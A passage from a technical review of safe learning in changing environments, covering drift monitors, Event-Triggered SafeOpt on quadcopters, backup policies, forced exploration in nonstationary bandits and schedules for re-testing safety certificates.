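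An invalid certificate doesn't always mean danger. In another test, an added disturbance made a certificate invalid and set off the alarm in 47 percent of runs, yet no run became unsafe. This kind of monitor signals that the agent's guarantee no longer holds, which matters to a pessimistic agent even if no harm follows.

With text and images, it is hard to know which changes to look for. A monitor designed for blurred images will detect blur quickly but may miss other changes, while a general one is slower at detecting every kind of change. After each observation, the monitor by Zhou and colleagues updates its hypothesis about what has changed, sometimes using a language model, and bets on that hypothesis before the next observation arrives. It compares new items with a sample from before the change. The false-alarm guarantee is exact only in the limit of a very large sample, although 30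 items were enough in their tests. On three real data streams, including one from an AI tool that writes clinical notes, monitors that updated their hypotheses detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. But these monitors react to any change in the data, so someone still has to judge whether the change is harmful.

### What these tests cannot see

A pessimistic agent may hold certificates for many actions but take only a few of those actions. If the stimulator applies setting 2 every day, its readings won't reveal a change that affects only setting 3. Setting 3 can therefore keep a stale certificate without any monitor detecting a problem, unless the agent samples that setting occasionally.

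A running average can be slow to reveal a gradual rise in risk. Suppose an action causes harm 2 percent of the time and the tolerated increase is 5 percentage points, so the alarm limit is 7 percent. After 1,000 stable uses, the risk begins to rise by 0.01 percentage points per use. After 500 such uses, it passes 7 percent. But the average since deployment reaches 7 percent only 1,618 uses after the rise began, when the current risk is already 18 percent, and statistical uncertainty delays the alarm further. Zhang and colleagues defend the running average because they want to detect lasting deterioration rather than momentary lapses. This makes sense when an alarm leads to costly retraining, but less so when a few bad actions could cause serious harm. A test of the current risk avoids averaging over the whole deployment, but it still needs time to collect evidence.

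Rare disasters are even harder to detect. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe rises from 1 in 100,000 uses to 1 in 1,000. A test with a tolerance of one percentage point treats this increase as harmless. Lowering the tolerance to zero doesn't help before the first catastrophe, because until then the record contains no accidents, just like the record of an action that is still safe. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas also requires losses to have a fixed maximum. If a scratch and a destroyed rover both count as a loss of 1, the test can't distinguish them, but if the scratch counts as only 0.001, even frequent scratches barely raise the average loss.

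Near misses can help an agent notice that a safe action has become dangerous only if they have the same cause as the disaster. For example, if a car keeps stopping closer to obstacles, that can reveal worn brakes but not a cracked axle.

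## What should the agent do once it suspects a change?

An alarm means that conditions have probably changed, but it doesn't show which of the agent's actions are still safe. The agent needs a safe way to act in the meantime, and it has to decide which of its old data still apply. To act safely, many methods rely on a backup policy that the designers assume will stay safe. Holzapfel and colleagues combine such a policy with SafeOpt in Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSO), which they tested on small quadcopters.

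### Event-Triggered SafeOpt, step by step

In these tests, an action is a choice of four gains, numbers that determine how strongly the quadcopter corrects errors in its position. In each round, the quadcopter flies a course with one set of gains and receives a penalty that grows with its distance from a series of waypoints. The safety threshold is a cap on this penalty. The gains in the manufacturer's firmware are the backup.

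1. The agent flies one round with the backup gains and sets the safety threshold from the result.
2. It explores with SafeOpt for a fixed number of rounds, then keeps using the gains with the best predicted result.
3. After every round, it compares the penalty with the model's prediction and raises an alarm if the gap is too large.
4. After an alarm, it discards all its data except the reading that caused the alarm. It flies the backup again and sets a new threshold from the result.
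5. It starts exploring again from the backup.

The alarm rule comes from Brunzema et al. and needs no drift rate. The agent raises an alarm if

|y − μ(x)| > √ρ · σ(x) + w,

where y is the observed penalty, μ(x) the prediction and σ(x) the uncertainty of the prediction. The term w allows for noise. Both √ρ and w grow slowly with the number of rounds since the last restart, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm in a fixed world. Unlike CUSUM, the rule judges each reading separately, so a series of small surprises doesn't add up to an alarm.

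Holzapfel and colleagues worried that this rule could miss changes late in a run, so in their tests they multiplied the first term by 3/4 and the noise term by 1/4. With these factors, the limit on false alarms no longer holds.

In the stimulator example, with a false-alarm limit of 10 percent, the full threshold after 100 good sessions is about 5.5 points. The electrode shift lowers the score of setting 2 by only 3.3 points, so the alarm has about a 1 percent chance of going off in the first harmful session. That chance then falls because each harmful reading pulls the prediction towards the new score, so the alarm will probably never go off. The reduced threshold of about 1.6 points would have a 95 percent chance of catching the shift in the first harmful session, but noise alone would exceed it in about one session in ten.

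### Crashes in simulation and on hardware

The most dangerous change in the tests affected the attitude controller, which tilts the quadcopter. Holzapfel and colleagues cut its gains to 65 percent of normal in simulation and to 40 percent on the real machine. They compared ETSO with two versions of SafeOpt, one that explored throughout the run and one that stopped exploring before the change and kept the gains it had chosen.

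| Test | SafeOpt, exploring throughout | SafeOpt, exploration stopped | ETSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 50 crashes in 50 runs | none | none |
| Hardware | 2 crashes in 10 runs | 2 crashes in 10 runs | none in 10 runs |

In simulation, the crashes came from exploring with stale certificates rather than from the change itself, since the version of SafeOpt that had stopped exploring survived the change too. On hardware, even that version crashed twice. Holzapfel and colleagues note that one flight could influence the next despite a pause between them. The hardware result favours ETSO, but the numbers are small. If all three methods had been equally risky, there would still have been about an 18 percent chance that none of the four crashes happened in ETSO's ten runs.

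ETSO also did not reset after a harmless change. When the course changed from a figure eight to an hourglass shape in the same plane, the penalty barely changed and the agent kept its tuned gains, which performed better than the backup. When the new figure eight included changes in altitude, the agent reset, explored again and found better gains than the version of SafeOpt that had stopped exploring.

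### Three assumptions behind the safety proof

Holzapfel and colleagues prove that ETSO remains safe across changes, with the same high probability as SafeOpt in a fixed world. Between changes, SafeOpt's guarantee applies. When a change comes, the agent detects it, survives it and returns to a safe backup. The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from its assumptions.

This approach first assumes that the agent detects every change that matters. Li and colleagues, who developed TVSafeOpt, object that the trigger may not go off reliably during changes. The trigger's threshold supports their objection because it rises with σ(x), and SafeOpt deliberately picks actions with a large σ(x). The trigger is therefore least sensitive while the agent is exploring. Like other monitors, it also misses changes that affect only actions the agent isn't taking, as Brunzema et al. point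 out.

The proof also assumes that the action in use when the change happens is survivable. If detection takes three rounds, an exploring agent may have tried two other actions by then, and the assumption doesn't cover those. The proof therefore holds only if the alarm goes off after a single reading.

Holzapfel and colleagues suggest stopping a round partway through when a single bad round could be fatal. *GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt in this way, with the agent watching the robot's state during each trial and switching to a backup if danger is imminent. But the agent learns from earlier trials which states require a switch and which backups work there, so a change can make this knowledge stale too.

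The last assumption is that the backup gains stay safe in every condition. The safety threshold also depends on them, because the agent recalculates it from the backup's latest result. With the values used in the tests, the agent accepts gains whose penalty is up to about 23 percent higher than the backup's. Recalculating the threshold makes sense when a harder course raises every penalty, since a fixed threshold might then rule out all gains.

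Letting the threshold rise with the backup's penalty is risky when the physical limit stays the same. Suppose a quadcopter crashes at a penalty of 15, and a fault raises the backup's penalty from 10 to 13. The backup is still safe at 13, but the threshold rises from 12.3 to 16, which is above the crash point, so the agent could certify gains that cause a crash. Holzapfel and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the threshold always stays on the safe side of the point of failure. An engineer who knows that point could enforce it as a second, fixed limit.

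### How a backup goes stale

The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines a backup policy as one that keeps the system inside a known safe region once it is there. The policy must also be able to return the system to that region within a set time from any state in a surrounding recoverable region, without breaking a safety limit.

A change can shrink the recoverable region even if the backup policy stays the same. For example, suppose a car's backup policy is to brake to a stop. At 20 metres per second, brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second squared stop it in 25 metres. If the brakes are wet and half as strong, it needs 50 metres. A car 30 metres from an obstacle could therefore stop in time before the change but not after it.

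Some methods recheck the backup before each use by simulating what would happen. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) distinguishes such a fallback policy from a true backup, because a simulation of limited length cannot show that the system stays safe afterwards. Relying on a single fallback can also lead to violations that another would have avoided, so the method checks several in parallel. In the example, steering into a free lane might still work when braking no longer does. But the simulation must also account for how weak the brakes have become, which an agent that has just raised an alarm may not know yet.

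### Discarding, down-weighting or storing old data

ETSO discards almost everything after an alarm. This removes stale readings, but the agent then has to run new trials to recover any information that was still valid. *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2016) describes two alternatives that need no alarm. The agent can reset at fixed intervals or gradually give old readings less weight.

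Brunzema et al. compared these options on problems without safety limits. Resetting after an alarm always beat resetting at fixed intervals. Gradual down-weighting did best when the environment changed at a constant, known rate. Alarm-triggered resets beat it when the assumed rate was wrong, when friction in a simulated cart-pole suddenly rose to 2.5 times its old value, and in a task of finding the warmest of 46 temperature sensors.

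Down-weighting old data also lets a pessimistic agent's certificates expire without an alarm, as in TVSafeOpt. A comparison of rewards doesn't measure this advantage. But down-weighting responds slowly to a sudden break. At the rate of change that Brunzema et al. assumed for the temperature data, a reading from 15 steps ago still has a correlation of 0.80 with the present. An agent could do both, down-weighting data all the time and discarding them after an alarm.

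A full reset is also wasteful if only part of the environment has changed. After rain, a rover's records from a clay slope may be useless while those from bare rock are still valid. In *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026), the agent chooses a separate history for each state and action in its model. It starts with data from the current period and adds earlier periods one at a time, the most recent first. It stops when no single value fits all the resulting confidence intervals.

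Maity and colleagues study a model in which at most a fraction ε of the entries changes between periods of H observations. They prove that, when ε is small relative to the number of states, the long-run average loss of reward is at most proportional to √(ε/H), up to logarithmic factors. The agent needs to store summaries of only about 1/ε past periods.

However, under their rule the agent uses old data until new data contradict them. At the start of a period there are no new data, so the agent uses the old estimates everywhere. A pessimistic agent would need the opposite rule, which uses an old record only after new evidence supports it. The proof also assumes that the agent knows when each period begins. Like SPIN, it requires some chance of trying every action in every state, which a pessimistic agent cannot accept.

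### Storing what worked for conditions that return

If conditions recur, the agent may benefit from keeping old data that it doesn't currently use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) notes that methods that simply relearn lose their old policies, while an early system that kept a model for every condition needed a lot of memory.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (Vicco Zarate and Vicco, 2026) describes an agent that stores small neural-network policies instead. When the agent detects a change in the physics of its environment, it checks whether it has met similar physics before and, if so, retrieves a policy that worked then. In 30 repetitions of a pole-balancing task, it averaged a success rate of 83.2 percent across five environments. It adapted more slowly than PPO, a standard learning algorithm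 that keeps a single policy.

The agent also has to restart the environment to try out new policies. For a simulated running robot, it makes a special test movement to identify the physics. On a real machine, the restarts and the test movement would each need their own certificate. A stored certificate depends on the agent recognizing current conditions correctly. If a rover mistakes damp clay for dry clay, the certificate it retrieves is stale from the first step. It would be safer to use stored records to decide which actions to test first, while still requiring new evidence before certifying them.

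In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single neural network can retain safe behaviour through repeated changes. Two of their three simulated robots, a two-legged runner and a four-legged one, had to stay below a speed limit while they lost legs and got them back. The third, a robot arm, had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three tasks, without tipping a coffee mug. The agents knew when each change happened, and the limits applied on average, not at every step.

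One of their methods, Safe EWC, subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. It also discourages changes to network weights that mattered in earlier conditions, by adding a penalty for each weight θ,

(λ/2) · F · (θ − θ*)²,

where θ* is the weight's old value, F measures how important it was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows results for the robot arm, averaged over tasks and five runs. The cost adds up how far the mug tipped.

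| Method | Tasks completed | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety limit | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO, safety limit but no protection against forgetting | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID, stricter enforcement of the limit | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 |

When the task changed from the faucet to the button, violations by the CPO agent rose sharply, although the rule about the mug was the same. They rose again when the button task returned, so the agent had not retained what it learned the first time. Safe EWC avoided these spikes, but it completed only 14 percent of its tasks. The arm may therefore have had fewer chances to hit the mug, so the low violation count isn't clear evidence that the agent remembered the rule.

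The running robots give better evidence, because Safe EWC earned about as much reward on them as CPO did. Its cost was 312 on the four-legged robot, against 886 for CPO. On the two-legged robot it was 393 against 496, a small difference given how much the results varied. Coursey and colleagues also tried a method that replays old experience, but it ran out of memory on the four-legged robot and on the arm.

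### Returning regularly to standard care

In medicine, the backup is often the standard treatment. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) calls a new treatment safe if its result is at most a tolerance ω worse than what standard care would have achieved. Nobody can observe both results for the same patient at the same time, so the agent has to estimate the result of standard care.

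The agent fits a prediction model to one part of the standard-care records and uses the other part, the calibration data, to measure how far the predictions fall short. Suppose the model predicts that standard care would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, and in 99 percent of the calibration records the true reduction was at most 4 points above the prediction. The agent then assumes that standard care could have achieved a reduction of 14 points. With a tolerance of 2 points, a new treatment must achieve at least 12.

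These records can go stale when the patient population changes. If the agent detects a sudden change, it pauses the search, observes the new patients and re-weights the calibration data. For example, if patients over 70 made up 10 percent of the old group and make up 40 percent of the new one, each of their records counts four times as much. If the change is gradual, older records lose weight over time, and the agent gives standard care at every second step to collect new ones. This keeps the comparison up to date, but the agent can use only half its steps to look for something better than standard care.

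Avery and colleagues tested both versions on artificial data, with a permitted violation rate of 10 percent and ten runs per setting. In one test, a variable that influenced the outcome jumped from the range 0 to 1 to the range 4 to 5. With the correct weights, the violation rate stayed below the limit. When the agent ignored the jump, the guarantee failed, and it failed worst when the jump came early. Since the two ranges don't overlap, no weighting of the old records could have represented the new conditions. The success with correct weights was probably due mostly to the 100 new calibration points that the agent collected after the jump.

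The guarantee covers changes in who the patients are, provided the agent detects them at once and knows the right weights. It does not cover changes in how the same patient responds, such as the electrode shift. The algorithm counts standard care as safe by definition. If standard care becomes harmful, the agent can keep giving it without recording a violation, and a new treatment only has to be about as good as that harmful care.

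### When no backup is safe, or stopping does harm

Suppose the electrode shift lowered every score by 3.3. Even setting 1, the highest-scoring setting and the natural backup, would fall to 4.9 and become harmful. An agent that based its threshold on the backup's new result, as ETSO does, might still certify setting 1. An agent with a fixed threshold would have no permitted setting. TVSafeOpt stops then, which is sensible only if switching off the stimulator is safe for the patient.

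Stopping is also an action, and its safety can change. A car can safely stop in an empty car park but not in the fast lane of a motorway. Designers could therefore give stopping its own safety value and certificate instead of treating it as always safe.

Sometimes the agent can reduce the danger without stopping. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera. When a detector flags a failure of the camera-based controller, a fallback controller slows the aircraft. In two examples, this kept the aircraft on the runway when the original controller would have steered it off. The fallback controller appreciably shrank the set of starting states that lead to failure but did not eliminate it.

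The agent can also try to avoid situations that would leave it without a safe option, but this helps only if it acts before the change. Tomashevskiy states that the safety properties of LILAC+, the system tested on a simulated highway, hold only if at least one safe action or workable fallback exists. LILAC+ can therefore rule out actions that lead towards states where conditions may change faster than the agent can safely adapt. For example, a car might stay beside a free lane before traffic gets dense.

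If the agent is in a state with no safe option, a certificate can't help it choose, because every action fails the test. It could instead take the action with the least harmful worst case. For the stimulator, that means comparing setting 1 with switching off, on a scale that includes the harm from stopping. But the agent took its readings before the shift, so it needs new ones to make the comparison, and each new reading may harm the patient.

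## Can an agent re-test enough to keep up with a changing world?

An agent can keep its certificates from expiring by re-testing actions, but each test takes a step, so it can renew only a limited number of them. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem using bandits without safety limits, where a bad choice only reduces reward. Even there, an agent in a changing world has to keep trying options that look poor.

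### Why an agent misses improvements

In a fixed world, a good bandit algorithm tries poor options more and more rarely. UCB, a standard optimistic algorithm, takes the option with the highest upper confidence bound and chooses a clearly inferior option only about log T times in T steps. This earns more reward while the option stays inferior, but if it becomes the best one, the agent won't find out until it tries that option again.

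Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that no algorithm can escape this trade-off. They measure regret against an agent that always chooses the option that is best at the moment, and they compare two worlds. In one, nothing changes. In the other, the worst option becomes the best for one stretch of the run, at a random time. The two regrets satisfy

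R_changing ≥ C · T / R_fixed,

where C depends on the differences in reward and on how easily the agent can tell the option's new rewards from its old ones. The theorem leaves out agents that try the worst option extremely rarely or extremely often.

The proof divides the run into equal periods and improves the option in one of them. An agent that seldom tries the option gets few readings in any one period, so it behaves almost as if nothing had changed. Suppose a run has 10,000 steps, the option is normally 0.2 worse than the best alternative, the change makes it 0.2 better than that alternative, and a single test is enough to detect the change. With 10 evenly spaced tests, the agent gives up 2 units of reward if nothing changes, but it can miss an improvement for 1,000 steps and lose 200. With 1,000 tests, it gives up 200 units if nothing changes and can lose 2 by missing an improvement.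 With 100 tests, the square root of 10,000, both figures are 20.

So no agent can keep its regret below the order of √T in both worlds. UCB, which makes only about log T tests, can lose on the order of T/log T. Later papers usually cite this result from the published version, *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems* (2011).

In a simulation by Garivier and Moulines, UCB was also slow to leave an option that had got worse. The option's success rate rose from 40 to 90 percent at step 3,000 and fell back at step 5,000. UCB switched to it quickly after the rise, because it had tried the option so rarely that the confidence interval was still wide. After the fall, UCB took a very long time to switch back, because the option's average still included all the good readings. Versions of UCB that discount or discard old readings adapted much faster.

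### Forced exploration

The usual remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent tries every option on a schedule, however poor it looks. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) combines it with a change detector. Its algorithm, GLR-klUCB, assumes a world that stays fixed between abrupt changes. A refined version of UCB makes most of the choices. The detector splits each option's record at every possible point and compares the averages before and after, so unlike CUSUM it needs no assumption about either average. After an alarm, the agent discards its data and starts again.

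The share of steps that the agent spends on forced tests is

α = α₀ · √( k·A·ln T / T ),

where A is the number of options, k is one more than the number of alarms so far, and the user chooses α₀. With three options, 20,000 steps and α₀ = 1, the agent starts by spending 3.9 percent of its steps on forced tests and tries each option at least once every 77 steps. After four alarms the share is 8.6 percent, and the interval is 34 steps.

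*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) explains why the share takes this form. Forced tests reduce total reward by up to about α·T. A detector needs about log T readings of an option to notice a change, which takes (A/α)·log T steps. Over N changes, this delay reduces reward by about N·(A/α)·log T. The two losses are equal, at about √(A·N·T·log T) each, when α is about √(A·N·log T / T). Without forced tests, UCB would need on the order of T steps to collect log T readings of a poor option, so a change could go unnoticed for most of the run.

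They also prove that for any algorithm there is some world with at most N changes in which its regret is at least

(σ/27) · √( (A − 1)·T·(N + 1) ),

where σ is the noise level. The detection methods therefore come within a factor of about √(log T) of the best possible rate. But if changes keep coming at a constant average rate, N grows in proportion to T, and so does this minimum. The agent then loses some reward per step for as long as it runs.

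*Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) makes the schedule of forced tests depend on the time since the last alarm. With four options and the paper's parameter α set to 1, the agent tries all four in turn starting 1, 9, 25 and 49 steps after an alarm, and so on through the odd squares. After 10,000 steps without an alarm, it has made 200 forced tests. The agent doesn't need to know how many changes to expect, because every alarm makes the tests frequent again.

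*DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends these methods to problems in which the agent can infer the value of one action from others, so it needs forced tests on only some actions. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) extends them to options that keep changing state while the agent isn't using them, as radio channels do. In this setting, a detector can mistake an ordinary fluctuation for a lasting change.

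| Method | Forced tests become more frequent | Regret, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| GLR-klUCB | with each alarm | √(A·N·T·log T) / Δ² |
| Modular detection (2025) | with each alarm | √(A·N·T·log T) |
| Diminishing exploration | right after an alarm, then less so | √(A·N·T·log T) |
| DAL, linear rewards with d features | with each alarm | d·√(N·T), times log factors |
| Restless options | right after an alarm, then less so | √(L·A·N·T), times log factors |

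Δ is the size of the smallest change. L is the mixing time, roughly how long an option's earlier state continues to affect its current one. The last row shows only the extra regret compared with an agent that knows when to restart. All these rates hold only if changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect its readings.

### Do forced tests pay off in practice?

Besson and colleagues tested GLR-klUCB on a problem with three options and four evenly spaced changes that each affected every option. The table gives the regret for runs of different lengths.

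| Steps | Restarts at the true change times | No detection or forced tests | GLR-klUCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 65 | 162 | 209 |
| 20,000 | 95 | 541 | 443 |
| 100,000 | 127 | 2,425 | 989 |

In the short run, detection and forced tests raised regret. In the longest run they cut it by more than half, although even 100,000 steps were far too few for the theorem's spacing condition to hold. On a large set of random problems, plain klUCB had a regret of 515, against 611 for GLR-klUCB. With a tenth as many forced tests, GLR-klUCB's regret fell to 252. Besson and colleagues point out that in some of these problems the best option may never have changed.

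Huang and colleagues switched forced exploration off altogether in runs of ten million steps with about 126 changes. Regret rose from 20,729 to 22,260, and the agent detected an average of 120.9 changes instead of 121.8. They conclude that forced exploration is worthwhile over long runs, but with only 20 runs per version, the difference is well within the random variation. Forced exploration protects against a worst case in which an unused option improves unnoticed, and this may have been rare in these tests.

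In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents detected up to 88.5 percent of changes that came about 10,200 steps apart, but only 2 to 6 percent of those that came 32 steps apart. They still had lower regret than plain UCB at the faster pace, because even occasional restarts clear out old data.

### When options can only get worse

Forced tests detect improvements in options the agent isn't using. If rewards can only fall, as when news articles lose readers, an unused option cannot improve. Besson and colleagues describe work by Seznec and others (2020) on this case, in which an algorithm without forced exploration can keep its regret to the order of log T on some problems. If the option in use gets worse, the agent observes the decline in the rewards it receives and then tries another.

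Forced tests are also unnecessary if every option changes at the same time, because the agent can then detect the change from the option it is already using. This would apply to an electrode shift that lowers the score of every stimulator setting, but not to a shift that affects only one setting.

### What a safety limit changes

A pessimistic agent can detect a decline in the action it is using, but not in a certified action it isn't using. If the unused action has declined, the agent's first new reading when it returns to that action may already be a violation, whereas an agent without a safety limit would lose only a little reward. The finding that falling rewards require no forced tests therefore doesn't carry over to safety. The agent has to re-test the unused action while it is still safe, or let the certificate expire.

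An action outside the certified set may also improve. Suppose a formerly harmful action becomes safe and is now 0.2 better per step than any certified one. Ordinary forced exploration would eventually find it, but a pessimistic agent may not try it. If it doesn't, it loses 0.2 at every step, or 2,000 over 10,000 steps. Testing certified actions more often doesn't help unless those tests also certify the improved action.

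Li, Hsieh and Huang offer a version of their bandit method that avoids needless restarts by ignoring an alarm if the same option still seems to be the best. Ignoring such an alarm would be dangerous for a pessimistic agent, because the best action can stay the best while its safety value falls below the threshold.

### How many certificates can one agent keep?

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose every action's lower bound is 0.6 above the threshold just after a test, and the drift rate is 0.05 per step. Each certificate then lasts 11 steps, by the lifetime formula for TVSafeOpt. Suppose also that the agent makes one test per step, and that each test fully renews the tested action's certificate but gives no information about the other actions. The agent can then keep at most 11 actions certified by testing them in rotation, because with 12, each certificate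 would expire before the action's next test.

If the drift rate doubles, a certificate lasts 5 steps and the limit falls to 5 actions. If noise means that each renewal takes three tests, the limit at the original drift rate falls from 11 actions to 3. If both happen, the limit falls to 1.

Actions usually have different margins and therefore different lifetimes. An action whose certificate lasts n steps and needs r tests per renewal takes up a share r/n of the agent's steps, and the shares of all actions can't add up to more than 1. For the stimulator, with one test per renewal and the lifetimes calculated earlier, the shares are:

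| Drift rate per session | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 2% | 9% | 14% |
| 0.10 | 4% | 5% | 20% | 29% |
| 0.30 | 14% | 17% | 100% | 131% |

At a rate of 0.30, the stimulator can't keep all three settings, but it can easily keep settings 1 and 2 if it drops setting 3.

A total share below 1 does not guarantee that a schedule exists. For example, three actions whose certificates last 2, 3 and 100 steps have a total share of 0.84, but no schedule can keep all three certificates valid. The agent must test the first action at least every second step. Whenever it tests the third action, it must therefore test the first on the steps directly before and after, so it goes three steps in a row without testing the second.

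Each use of an action also tests it, so the agent's preferred action needs no extra tests. When the agent tests another action, it gives up the difference in reward between the two. Several identical machines that share their readings could maintain more certificates, because ten machines make ten tests per step, but only if they all change in the same way.

### Noise and drift together

The number of tests per renewal is partly the agent's choice. Averaging more readings reduces the noise, but the older readings are more out of date. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example, and the agent rotates through M actions. It bases each lower bound on the average of the last r readings of that action. By the time the action's next turn comes, those readings are M·(r + 1)/2 steps old on average. With a drift rate of L, the agent must therefore subtract

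2/√r + L·M·(r + 1)/2

from the average. The first term allows for noise and the second for drift. M and L appear only as a product, so ten actions that drift by 0.05 per step are as hard to track as one that drifts by 0.5.

With the best choice of r and a drift rate of 0.05, the agent could keep 18 actions like setting 2, whose true score is 2.8 above the threshold, but only one like setting 3, whose true score is 1.1 above it. At a drift rate of 0.10, it could keep nine like setting 2 and none like setting 3. No schedule can keep an action like setting 3 at the higher rate with this method, because even constant use doesn't produce enough fresh readings. A guarantee for the whole run would need intervals wider than two standard deviations, which would lower these limits further.

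### How similar actions share tests

If actions are similar, one test can renew several certificates. In the earlier example, with a lower bound of 0.6 and a drift rate of 0.05, suppose the actions lie in a row and the safety values of neighbours differ by at most 0.1. The agent divides the row into groups and tests only the middle action of each group. The outermost actions of each group have the lowest guaranteed values, so they determine how often the agent must test the group.

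| Actions per group | Steps between tests | Actions the agent can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 7 | 35 |
| 7 | 5 | 35 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |

Similarity more than triples the limit here, but larger groups eventually make things worse. The agent also relies on certificates for actions it never tests. If a change makes one of these actions less similar to its neighbours than the Lipschitz constant allows, the agent can miss the danger.

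Gerogiannis and colleagues use similarity between actions to reduce the number of forced tests. Their agent tests only a covering set of actions, chosen so that any change in the reward function alters the reward of at least one of them. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, any d actions with linearly independent feature vectors are enough. In one of their experiments, ten actions could cover a hundred.

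Testing a covering set tells the agent that something has changed, but to certify actions it needs a bound on each one's value. In the linear case the agent can calculate these bounds, but errors may grow. Suppose an untested action's features equal three times those of one tested action minus twice those of another. If the agent knows both tested values to within 0.1, it knows the untested action's value only to within 0.5. A pessimistic agent also has to build its covering set from certified actions, so if none of them involves a feature, it can't detect a change in that feature's effect.

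For smooth reward functions, Gerogiannis and colleagues space the tested actions closely enough that a sufficiently large change in an untested action's reward must also change the reward of at least one tested action. But their spacing rule guarantees only that the change in the tested action's reward is greater than zero, so it could be too small to detect in a useful time.

DAL beat competing methods on nine real data sets, but its linear tests provide little evidence about regular forced exploration. With ten covering actions and a run of 50,000 steps, the schedule has one round of forced tests at the start and the next about 165,000 steps later, long after the run ends. Each alarm restarts and shortens the cycle, but most of the detection probably relied on actions the agent chose anyway. In a separate test with random drift, DAL did better than a method that discounts old data when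 the drift was slow, and worse when it was fast. Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest that slow drift is hard to distinguish from noise, so ignoring it loses little reward. However, a pessimistic agent that ignores slow drift can use up its margin.

### Why expiry can be permanent

In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent can retry a neglected option at any time. But once an action's safety certificate has expired, a pessimistic agent can regain that action only through a certified neighbour, by working outwards from the backup policy, or with outside information, such as a supervisor's advice or data from a similar machine.

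Suppose the certificate for setting 3 of the stimulator has expired and the drift rate is 0.10. A fresh test of setting 2 gives a lower bound of 7.2 on its score. Neighbouring scores differ by at most 2, so setting 3 must score at least 7.2 − 2 − 0.1 = 5.1 in the next session, and its certificate is renewed. But if setting 2 has drifted downwards and a fresh test gives a lower bound of only 7.0, the result for setting 3 is 4.9, which is too low to renew the certificate. The agent can't use setting 3 again, even if its true score is still 6.1.

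The route back can also disappear. For example, an agent might reach a group of good actions in a row through a single action in the middle, which later becomes unsafe. The agent can keep using the good actions as long as it keeps re-testing them. If it lets their safety certificates expire, it has no safe way back, even though the good actions haven't changed. Re-testing is therefore worth more to a pessimistic agent than to an ordinary one, because it also preserves access that the agent might not be able to regain.

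Much like a seed set, a backup policy gives the agent a place to restart, but the agent can regain only the actions it can reach from there under current conditions.

### When the certified set holds, shrinks or vanishes

At a drift rate of 0.70 per session, certificates for settings 1 and 2 last two sessions each, and setting 3 has none. If renewing a certificate takes one reading, the agent can keep both by alternating between the two settings. If it takes two readings, the agent can keep only one, and must use that setting in every session. If it takes three, even setting 1 expires before the agent has enough data to renew it, and the certified set is empty.

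More generally, an agent can keep its chosen actions certified if they remain safe by a wide enough margin and it has enough steps to renew their certificates. If it can't renew them all, the set of certified actions shrinks, perhaps to the backup alone. If it can't renew the backup's certificate in time either, the set becomes empty, unless the backup's safety depends on something other than recent tests, such as a mechanical brake that engineers inspect separately.

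If the actions are unrelated, the set of certified actions tends to stop shrinking by itself. Each certificate that expires frees steps for re-testing the other actions, so the remaining certificates become easier to renew. But if the actions are similar, the agent may have certified several of them from a single test. In the example with groups of five, losing the middle action can mean losing the whole group.

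An ordinary bandit agent has no comparable point at which it stops working. When changes came every 32 steps in the tests by Huang and colleagues, the agents missed nearly all of them and simply earned less. A pessimistic agent that missed as many changes would either keep stale certificates or, if it let them expire, soon run out of actions it was allowed to take.

### Which action to re-test next

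A simple rule is to re-test the action whose certificate expires first. This works well if the agent has steps to spare, but otherwise the agent spends too many of its tests on the actions with the smallest margins, which need re-testing most often. At a drift rate of 0.30, the stimulator would spend most of its sessions on setting 3 and could lose settings 1 and 2, both of which are better. The agent should first reserve enough tests for the backup, then choose among the other actions by how useful they are.

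An action can be useful because it earns a high reward, because it might do so after a change, or because it lets the agent certify other actions. At a drift rate of 0.10, keeping setting 3 certified takes a fifth of all sessions. Its true score is 2.1 points below that of setting 1, so this lowers the average score by 0.42 points per session. Setting 3 also can't certify setting 4, so the agent would probably do better to let setting 3's certificate expire. Setting 2 is worth keeping certified even if the agent rarely needs it, because this lowers the average score much less and setting 2 is the only route back to setting 3.

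The testing schedule also has to suit the kind of change. Diminishing exploration tests less often the longer it goes without detecting a change, which makes sense when changes are rare and abrupt. Under steady drift, certificates expire even when no change has been detected. With four options, the first two gaps between rounds of tests are 8 and 16 steps, so a certificate that lasts 11 steps would last through the first gap but expire during the second.

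The agent can re-test early if an error would do serious harm. A test on the last permitted step is as safe as one on the first if the assumed drift rate is correct, but it is the most likely to cause harm if the true rate is higher. Testing every 5 steps instead of every 11 would protect the agent even if the drift were twice as fast as assumed, but the agent could then keep only 5 unrelated actions certified instead of 11. For an action whose failure would destroy the machine, it may be better to test a milder neighbouring action and accept a shorter certificate.

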